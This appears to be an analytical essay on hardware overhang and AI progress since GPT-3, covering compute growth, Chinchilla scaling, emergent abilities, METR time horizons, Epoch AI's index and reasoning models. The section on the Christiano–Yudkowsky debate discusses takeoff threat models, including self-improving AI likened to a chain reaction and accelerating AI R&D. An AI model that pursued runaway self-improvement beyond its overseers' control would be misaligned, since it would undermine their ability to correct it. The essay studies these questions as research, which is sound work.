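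Gwern and Jones agreed that the hardware existed and that belief was missing, but disagreed about what would follow. Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophies after GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. Jones expected the results to persuade them quickly. When a reader suggested a 30 percent chance that Google was right to hold back, Jones answered that this left a 70 percent chance of being first with a trillion-dollar technology, and that nobody sane would refuse to spend a billion dollars on it. That reasoning is sound for anyone who accepts the 70 percent, but if Gwern was right about Google's managers, they would have put the figure far lower.

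### Training compute since GPT-3

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-3 and notable large runs after it. The last row uses New York Times figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

| Published | Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 |
| September 2021 | FLAN 137B | Google | 2.0 × 10^24 | 6 |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 8.6 × 10^23 | 3 |
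| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | 70 |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 5.0 × 10^25 | 160 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | 120 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 3.5–4.6 × 10^26 | 1,100–1,500 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1,600 |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | nearly 10^27 | about 3,000 |

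The compute figure for FLAN may be too high, since Epoch AI estimates less than a fifth as much for LaMDA, a Google model with the same number of parameters. Without FLAN, the largest training run of 2021 used only about three times as much compute as GPT-3.

GPT-4, published 32 months after Jones's post, was the first published model to exceed ten times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, about two years after the post. PaLM, published in April 2022, was close enough to the tenfold threshold that a modest error in the estimate would make it the first instead.

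Training runs probably reached the hundredfold mark in December 2023, after 41 months, with Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI rates its compute estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as low-precision, and the Gemini Ultra estimate relies partly on test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If GPT-4 used 1.5 times its estimated compute, it passed the mark in March 2023. If Gemini Ultra used half its estimated compute, the first clear case may be as late as summer 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, for which Epoch AI has good data.

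Grok 3 passed a thousand times GPT-3's training compute in February 2025, 55 months after the post. Epoch AI gives different figures for Grok 3 in two datasets, but even the lower one is just above that threshold. Grok 4 exceeds it by a wider margin.

Later runs are harder to rank because the leading companies publish few details. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Even the compute figure for GPT-6 Astra is less than half of what the largest run would have used by October 2026 if compute had grown fourfold a year since GPT-3. Growth in the largest runs may have slowed, or companies may have trained larger models without disclosing their compute.

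### Direction, size and timing

Nine months after the post, a reader asked Jones whether he had changed his mind. Jones replied that he now found the post "shrill" and that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears. GPT-3 had shocked him, and he had assumed his reaction was close to typical, but he was the only person he knew who had dropped everything afterwards to work on AI safety. He still believed that companies could afford projects orders of magnitude larger, but wrote that convincing the people with the budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought", and that he was not unhappy about this.

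He also made the forecast more precise, and the revised version was much better than the first. He took "measured in months" to mean 18 months at most, saw a substantial chance of something ten times as large as GPT-3 in that time, and thought a hundredfold increase very unlikely. If he was counting from the original post, the period ended in January 2022, when the largest published run was at most six times GPT-3. If he was counting from the review, it ended in late 2022, when PaLM had reached eight times GPT-3 and GPT-4 was finished but secret.

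Jones was right that training runs would get larger. The companies he named built far larger language models because they came to expect a return. He deserves only modest credit for this, because he knew that training compute had already been growing rapidly for years.

He was also right that training runs could grow 100 to 1,000 times larger at a price large companies could easily pay. The increase cost less than he allowed. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, spending on the largest training runs grows by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, GPT-3's $5 million becomes about $110 million by the end of 2023 and $300 million by early 2025, when the thousandfold run appeared.

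Jones was wrong about the timing, which was the part of his prediction that depended on the overhang. The hundredfold increase took about 41 months, more than twice the longest time he had allowed. He had cited a doubling time of 3.5 months for training compute. At that rate a hundredfold increase takes 23 months, so he was predicting that an already extremely fast trend would accelerate.

Extending the growth of the whole previous decade would have given a better forecast. Using only models released between 2010 and June 2020, Epoch AI finds growth of 3.2 times a year for all notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier models. Starting from GPT-3, the slower rate reaches a hundredfold in the spring of 2024 and the faster one in the autumn of 2022. The actual date, December 2023, falls between the two. However, nobody had assembled this dataset in 2020, and the shorter OpenAI trend that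 Jones cited would have given a date around April 2022, which is only about three months after his outer limit and still far too early.

The data in the same analysis show no sudden rise in training compute after GPT-3, contrary to any expectation that the model would set off a rapid increase. Growth in compute among the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year, most likely in mid-2020, with an uncertainty range from April 2019 to December 2021. Language models had started from a low base and grown exceptionally fast until GPT-3 caught up with the largest AI projects of other kinds.

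The word "larger" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to parameter count or training compute. In January 2021 Google published the Switch Transformer, whose biggest version has 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3. It uses only a small part of them for each token, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about a quarter of GPT-3's compute. The race looked well under way within six months by parameter count, but Jones's budget paid for compute, and Google had not yet matched GPT-3 on that measure.

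### The obstacles Jones listed

Besides money, Jones had named several things that might hold companies back, including the possibility that scaling would stop working. OpenAI's research suggested that the relation between compute and performance would break down at around 10,000 petaFLOPS-days, less than three times the compute used to train GPT-3. A reader thought this meant larger models could improve very little. Jones suspected that the limit came from the short passages of text in OpenAI's experiments, and Gwern replied that the estimate was too vague to conclude that the breakdown was so close. Developers have since gone about a thousand times further and still found larger runs worth paying for.

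Much of the explanation came from DeepMind in March 2022. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the best way to use a given amount of compute. They concluded that the number of parameters and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, whereas OpenAI's earlier research had favoured using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. To test their result, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on most tests than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

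GPT-3 and its first successors were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Jones had assumed that data needs rise with the square root of compute, and that a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens. The square-root relationship matches DeepMind's result. But he scaled up from the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 used, and a run with GPT-3's compute should have used about a trillion, by the usual rule of thumb from the Chinchilla work of twenty tokens per parameter.

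| Training compute | Tokens by Jones's method | Tokens by the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.3 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 3 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 9.5 trillion | 32 trillion |

Jones said he would be surprised if data were the binding constraint, since the world's 130 million books contain more than 10 trillion words. The data requirement turned out to be more than three times what he thought, but he was still right that data would not be the binding constraint at a hundred times the scale of GPT-3. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on over 15 trillion tokens. But a company that rushed into a hundredfold run in 2020 would have followed the older advice, built a model that was far too large, and wasted much of the money.

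The Chinchilla result also weakens his worry about the cost of running large models. He estimated that GPT-3 could produce 500 pages for a dollar, and that a model scaled up a thousandfold would cost $2 a page, which he still considered cheap. But the cost per page rises with the number of parameters, and part of a thousandfold increase in compute should go into training on more text. Under the Chinchilla rule, the larger model would have about nine times as many parameters as GPT-3, so a page would cost about two cents on the same hardware.

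GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and in the standard design the computation needed for attention rises with the square of the text's length. Jones doubted that models would soon handle anything as long as a novel. OpenAI launched GPT-4 with a version that accepted 32,768 tokens, and by early 2024 Google had a model that accepted a million. Developers overcame this limit at about the same time as the limit on compute, and there is little sign that it delayed the larger runs.

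He was sceptical of another possible deterrent, that competition might drive profits towards zero if many companies trained similar models. Several companies did, and Meta let others download its models for free, but investment kept rising. Fear of thin profits may have contributed to the caution of 2020 and 2021, but no public evidence distinguishes its effect from that of simple disbelief.

Networking was a harder problem. Jones noted that connecting 500,000 V100 processors is a very different challenge from connecting 500. He thought engineers could design methods for it, but that testing them might take longer than months. Epoch AI's data fit this. Megatron-Turing NLG used 4,480 chips in 2021 and PaLM used 6,144 in 2022. GPT-4 used an estimated 25,000, Grok 3 used 80,000 and Grok 4 used 200,000. Nobody needed 500,000 V100s, because each later chip did several times the work of a V100.

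### Whether the supply of chips ran out

Jones estimated that the chips for GPT-3 were worth about one percent of NVIDIA's quarterly data-centre sales, and warned that several companies scaling up their training runs a hundredfold at once could use up the supply. Factories could expand, but were unlikely to do so within months.

Under his assumptions, including 30 trillion operations per second per V100, finishing a hundredfold run in six months would take about 66,000 V100s, which would have cost around $660 million. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in the quarter to April 2020 was $1.14 billion. One company could have bought that many chips by taking more than half of a quarter's sales, so two could not have done so in the same quarter. Google was less exposed to this limit because it designs its own AI chips.

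Several companies did rush in at once, but not until 2023, after the success of ChatGPT. Processors then ran short, much as Jones had described. In May, Sam Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI would be glad if people used its products less, because it did not have enough processors. In September, the chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's chips, said it could meet only about 80 percent of the demand for the step that joins processors to their memory, and expected the shortage to last another year and a half. Production still expanded quickly by industrial standards, and NVIDIA's quarterly data-centre revenue rose from $4.3 billion in the spring of 2023 to $18.4 billion the following winter.

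The shortage had a more visible effect on who could train large models than on how large the largest ones became. The compute of the biggest run grew at least 17-fold in the 23 months between GPT-4 and Grok 3, or more than fourfold a year, which is close to the normal rate. It might have grown faster with unlimited chips. But chip supply cannot explain why so little happened in the 18 months after Jones's post, because no rush had begun.

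### Why the slack lasted for years

At the speed Jones assumed, Microsoft's 10,000-processor machine for OpenAI could have trained GPT-3 in about twelve days. A run ten times larger would have taken four months, so a tenfold increase was possible within his timeframe if OpenAI had given the whole machine to it. A hundredfold run would have taken more than three years. Finishing it in time would have required several more machines of that size, or better chips than existed at the time.

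Training compute grew about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, but the number of chips grew only twentyfold, from 10,000 to 200,000. The remaining factor of 80 came from faster chips, less precise and therefore quicker arithmetic, and longer runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training time. No company could have bought the chips of 2024 in 2020, however much money it had, and a run that lasts half a year delivers nothing until it ends. Companies also had a reason to wait, because the same calculation became cheaper every year.

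Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the easiest slack to use was gone by about 2018. Beyond roughly 10^22 FLOP, developers needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, and growth slowed. GPT-3 had already used thirty times that much compute. The slack that remained in 2020 was mostly unspent money, which takes time to turn into working data centres.

Growth that fast would also soon have run out of chips. *AI and Compute* (2022), from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, estimates that the trend of the 2010s would have required every AI chip available in the cloud by December 2025, and that a tenfold error in the number of chips would move that date by only one year. Training runs actually grew more slowly than that trend. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The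 largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year over much of that period, so they used up the spare capacity gradually, by taking a larger share of a growing supply.

Engineers also had to learn at each size before they could attempt the next. A reader of Jones's post guessed that a company might learn how to train a trillion-parameter model only by first training one with 100 billion. Chinchilla supports this, since DeepMind found the flaw in its training recipe by studying many smaller models after it had built Gopher. Companies were also persuaded by results from each size, rather than by GPT-3 alone as Jones had expected. By 2022 Gwern thought that both of Google's AI groups had moved a long way towards scaling, DeepMind sooner than Google Brain. Another reader had compared them with carmakers, who knew for fifteen years that electric cars were coming and still switched slowly.

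Even convinced companies do not put every available chip into one run. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A developer's next run is also not always larger than its last. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 in 2025 than for GPT-4.5, because refining a model after its initial training on text gave better returns at the time. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development still rose that year, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

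## Whether capabilities jumped when more compute was used

The largest training runs grew several times larger each year after 2020, so nobody has tested what a hundredfold increase within months would do. Capabilities could still have jumped. A modest increase in compute might have carried a model past a threshold, or a new method might have let companies suddenly get much more out of chips they already owned. Whether a step counts as a jump depends on how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, regardless of how much it surprised people.

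### Counting a jump in years

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best score on a test has risen by 2 points a year for ten years and now stands at 60. If a new program scores 72 a year later, it is 10 points, or five years, ahead of the trend, which would have given 62. If instead a series of programs raises the score by half a point every month, progress is three times faster than before, but no single program adds more than three months of progress at the earlier rate. And if experts expected the score to stay at 60 and it reaches 62, they made a poor forecast, but the trend hasn't changed.

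AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* applies this measure to the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings from 1984 to 2018. It finds no jump of more than ten years, the size AI Impacts was looking for. The most notable jump was one of four years, in 2008. That year a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead just as the association began testing some programs on a much faster computer. The average program gained about 120 rating points. Such computers were already on sale before the association replaced its old machine, so part of the jump came from a small hardware overhang.

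### Smooth loss and sudden scores

Developers train a language model to predict the next token of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls very regularly as training compute grows:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. The relationship is regular enough that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

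A smooth fall in loss can still produce a sudden rise in a task score. If a problem has ten steps that all have to be right, a model that gets each step right 60 percent of the time solves 0.6 percent of such problems. At 80 percent per step it solves 11 percent, and at 95 percent it solves 60 percent.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to sudden rises in ability. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved quickly. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much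 better.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, performance improved smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

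Later work supports parts of both positions. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tests models score no better than chance until their loss falls below a certain value, even when scoring gives partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) showed that training small models further on a task can help predict a rise that comes at up to about four times those models' compute. Sudden rises are therefore real on some tests but more predictable than Wei and colleagues thought.

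The scoring objection also has a practical limit, because a sum with only one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs the correct answer. A company that multiplied its compute a hundredfold in one step might well see many abilities appear at once. When compute grows more slowly, models pass the thresholds for different tasks at different times, so the average score over many tasks rises fairly smoothly.

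### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps the best-known long record of their capability. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success on a task to the time a person needs for it. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent.

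A model's time horizon describes task difficulty, and models usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

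In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it repeated the analysis with more long tasks (METR, 2026). The doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

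| Date of METR's estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 | Recent models | about 110 days | 10 times |

The doubling times are more reliable than the horizons of individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

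The longest time horizons are especially uncertain. METR warned that its earlier set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then revised it to 12.0 after correcting a mistake. Metavert adds that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of apparent successes as illegitimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the same model, a range equal to 15 or 16 months of progress at the rate since 2023.

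Time horizons are also an uneven measure of capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement can carry a model across the 2-to-30-minute range and look like a jump in capability.

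Within these limits, the record shows fast progress that has sped up, but no single model years ahead of the trend. Opus 4.6 looked like a large step because its horizon was about 12 hours, while its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five. At the rate since 2023, that increase takes five and a half months, so even if the 12-hour estimate is taken at face value, the model was only about three months early.

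### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, using Ho and colleagues' method. Epoch AI fits two straight lines to the scores of record-setting models since 2023. The first, for models that answer without extended reasoning, rises about 6 points a year. The second, for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, starts in September 2024 and rises 14 points a year.

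The 14-point line has held up well so far. Epoch AI fitted it to models released up to June 2026, and its extension reaches 166 in late September. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software, where Fable 5.1 scores 167.

Neither record measures ordinary work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 now lead the index, but when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff, none met the standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons inferred from the index with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's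 own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A jump in either record would show improvement on self-contained tasks that a computer can check, and the effect on other work could be much smaller.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, released a year earlier. If a large increase in compute causes a discontinuity, it should be visible here. METR's original figures give GPT-2 a horizon of about 2 seconds, GPT-3 about 9 seconds and GPT-4 about 5 minutes. Starting from GPT-2, a doubling time of seven months would give about 9 seconds for GPT-3 and 4 minutes for GPT-4. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR fitted the seven-month trend to these same models and had few others from those years.

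GPT-3 also continued the existing trend on Penn Treebank, an older test of how well a model predicts text. Gwern objected that this test had nothing to do with GPT-3's impact. In his view, nobody could tell from the score that one model would be useful and a slightly worse one a toy, and nobody at OpenAI could have predicted the size at which interesting behaviour would begin. GPT-3 therefore did not break the trend in text prediction, and the best evidence for a jump is that people found uses for GPT-3 that they had not found for GPT-2.

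GPT-4 more plausibly broke the trend. It scores 126 on Epoch AI's index, while Meta's LLaMA-65B, released three weeks before GPT-4, scores 110, and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scores 113. At 6 points a year, the 13-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 equals about two years of progress. GPT-4 then led the index for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record.

The two-year figure uses the rate from after GPT-4 because the index has too few earlier models to estimate the rate before it. The gap also reflects when companies chose to train and release models. GPT-4's training run was far larger than any published before it. If companies had released a few medium-sized models in between, the public would have seen several smaller steps. GPT-4 was probably a jump of a year or two in what people could use, and part of that jump came from money that companies could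 have spent earlier.

### Longer thinking as an overhang

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and the full o1 in December. It trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The table compares four models with Epoch AI's line for models without extended reasoning.

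| Model | Released | Index score | Line at that date | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 131.1 | −0.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 0.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 135.6 | 0.3 |

The full o1 was about sixteen months ahead of the old trend. GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI trained in the older way, was only four months ahead. Using compute differently therefore raised capability more than a bigger training run did.

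Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether this was a real break. On three of four measures, two separate lines, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and progress two to three times as fast afterwards, predicted later results better than any other curve. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the index's acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, and the acceleration of METR's horizons to October.

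WeirdML, the one measure that showed no acceleration, gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI also notes that developers made several changes within the same few months, so nobody can fully separate the effects of the new training from those of longer thinking.

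In OpenAI's own tests, o1 scored higher with more inference compute on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils. GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems and o1 solved 74 percent. When o1 wrote 64 answers to each problem and submitted the most common one, it solved 83 percent. With 1,000 answers and a learned scoring system to choose among them, it solved 93 percent. All three o1 scores came from the same model, with only the inference compute increased.

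The Chinese company DeepSeek provides the cleanest test of whether an overhang existed. It released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, 25 days later. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, a gain of about one year's progress at the old rate. According to DeepSeek, training V3 took about 2.8 million processor-hours and the extra training for R1 took 147,000, roughly 5 percent as much. The figure leaves out failed experiments, but a small amount of additional training still turned an existing model into a much better one on existing chips.

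Reasoning models are the strongest recent case of a hardware overhang. Developers already had trained models and chips that could run them for longer, but they lacked a training method that made long thinking worthwhile. Long answers still use more computing capacity, since the chips that produce one could have produced many short answers instead. OpenAI charged six times as much per token for o1-preview as for GPT-4o, and reasoning models use many more tokens.

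The overhang opened gradually, because part of the missing technique had been known for years. In 2022, Google researchers raised PaLM's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 18 to 57 percent just by putting worked solutions in the prompt, which led the model to write out its own steps.

It was also too small to sustain what followed. OpenAI said that o3 used about ten times as much compute as its predecessor, o1, for both reinforcement learning and thinking. Some people expected such increases to produce another jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached little more than two. Greenblatt concluded that progress that year was somewhat faster than before but had no very large jumps, despite far more reinforcement learning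 and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

If reasoning models had only used up a fixed stock of idle capacity, progress should have slowed again once it was gone. The index shows no slowdown up to autumn 2026. Larger budgets, further improvements in method and AI's contribution to research could all explain the continued pace.

### Forecasts that were too low

People sometimes cite bad forecasts as evidence that capabilities jumped. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9 percent.

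| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The forecasters had not expected MATH to pass 50 percent until 2025.

The forecasters underestimated how quickly MMLU scores would rise. GPT-3 scored 44 percent in 2020, and DeepMind's Gopher scored 60 percent in December 2021, a gain of about 10 points a year. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent a few months later, an increase of less than a year's gain at that rate. A straight line through the GPT-3 and Gopher scores would have come much closer to Chinchilla's result than the forecasters did, although they had to answer before Gopher appeared.

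The MATH result looks more like a real jump. PaLM solved 8.8 percent of the problems. Google trained it further on scientific and mathematical text, equal to about 3 percent of what PaLM had already been trained on, and the resulting model, Minerva, solved 33.6 percent. Generating many solutions with Minerva and taking the most common answer raised the score to 50.3 percent. The reasoning models that came two years later also improved by using more compute to answer each question.

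Dividing Minerva's gain on MATH by the previous rate, about 2 points a year, gives a discontinuity of more than twenty years. That number means very little, because MATH was only fifteen months old and the earlier scores lay on the flat lower part of its S-curve. Measuring a discontinuity in years requires a scale on which earlier progress was roughly steady, and few AI benchmarks last long enough to provide one.

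Even careful extrapolation can come out too low when the trend is getting steeper. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She set her median at 24 hours because recent progress might be faster, and her 80th percentile at about 40. Within weeks, the first estimate for Opus 4.6 was halfway to her median, and by November the best models had reached about a working week, close to her 80th percentile. She had underestimated the speed of progress, but these results don't require a discontinuity.

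### Christiano against Yudkowsky

In late 2021 Yudkowsky debated whether AI capabilities would jump with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) summarises the exchange. Christiano predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He reasoned that before anyone can build a valuable machine, someone can probably build a slightly worse one that is also valuable.

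Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only humans built spaceships and nuclear weapons. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could make their descendants much better at both. This is an overhang argument. He thought it would not apply to companies because they do select for usefulness, and if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, some company will make the change. He therefore expected fewer sudden advances like DeepMind's AlphaGo as investment in AI grew.

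Yudkowsky accepted that underlying trends may be smooth even as the world ends, but objected that nobody knows which point on a smooth curve corresponds to a dangerous ability. He also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which raising the multiplication factor from 0.999 to 1.001 turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows. Christiano answered that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, and offered to make predictions about any measure Yudkowsky cared about, including jobs and revenue.

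Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one question on which they disagreed, which was whether an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but a twofold difference in probability on one event is weak evidence about who understands AI progress. Google DeepMind had also come within one point of gold in 2024, so the improvement was gradual, as Christiano would expect.

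On the broad measures, the record since 2021 favours Christiano. Investment rose to hundreds of billions of dollars, and the clearest breaks in trend on Epoch AI's index amount to one or two years of progress. DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's new method within months. The evidence is weaker for Christiano's argument that companies leave no easy improvements unused, because they spent billions on language models when about 5 percent more training would have given them a year's worth of progress.

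Yudkowsky was right that smooth curves give little warning of particular abilities, as GPT-3 and Minerva showed. His central prediction is untested because it concerns AI that can greatly improve itself, and he, like Christiano, expected steady progress before that point. Christiano's main prediction, that world output will double over four years before it doubles in one, is also untested because neither has happened.

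### A smooth line made of small jumps

A steady, fast trend and a series of small overhangs can produce the same graph. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the next record-setting model extends from about 4 points below its trend line to 6 above. If a new method suddenly added 3 points, the jump would fall within that range and wouldn't stand out. Four such methods a year would account for 12 of the 14 points the index gains each year, and the graph would still look like a straight line.

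In the 2021 debate, Gwern described progress as a stack of S-shaped curves. Each new method starts slowly, improves quickly and then levels off, so the overall trend continues only if somebody finds the next method. On this view, an unbroken trend is a reason to expect more discoveries but doesn't guarantee them.

Only comparisons that hold most things constant, such as V3 against R1, can separate the two explanations, and companies rarely publish enough information to make them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes index scores for several Anthropic models. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, within a range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew the graph of these scores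 and found that it also fits a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot determine which description is right.

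## How much more better software could get from the same chips

DeepSeek turned an existing model into a much better one with about 5 percent more training. A broader overhang argument holds that such opportunities are common, because the methods in use are far from the best possible. If so, the chips people already own could support much more capable systems once someone discovers better methods. LessWrong's page on computing overhang cites chess programs that searched more and more moves ahead, and IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show Jeopardy by running many operations in parallel on large databases. Extra hardware helped both, but brute force was probably not the best way to use it.

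Researchers can measure some of the headroom an old computer had by running a recent program at that computer's speed. Any improvement over the programs of that time was already possible on the old computer. Nobody can measure the full headroom, because nobody knows what the best possible method is.

### A modern chess program on a 1994 computer

In August 2020 the LessWrong user hippke published a test of this kind in *Measuring hardware overhang*. Chess suits such a test because Elo ratings put players from different decades on roughly the same scale. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score about 64 percent of the available game points, and one rated 400 above should score about 91 percent. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, was rated about 2850 in 1997, when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips.

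The modern program was Stockfish 8, which searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with rules that people wrote. To imitate a slower processor with the same thinking time, hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish could search. He simulated 10,000 matches in which it played slower versions of itself and older programs, and he used the older programs' known ratings to anchor the rating scale. He then used old benchmark results to convert the number of positions into processor speed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

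Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400 when run at the speed of a 2019 computer, about 100,000 MIPS. At 68 MIPS, its rating fell to 2850, the same as Kasparov's. The 486-DX4-100, a desktop processor that Intel introduced in 1994, runs at 70 MIPS. An ordinary computer could therefore have played at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue did, if somebody had written the program. At its largest, the overhang was slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute.

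He estimated that the compute figures could be off by perhaps 20 percent, which matters little when the result is a factor of hundreds. The program also used the same amount of memory at every speed, probably more than most 486 owners had, but he later reported that memory has very little effect on Stockfish's rating.

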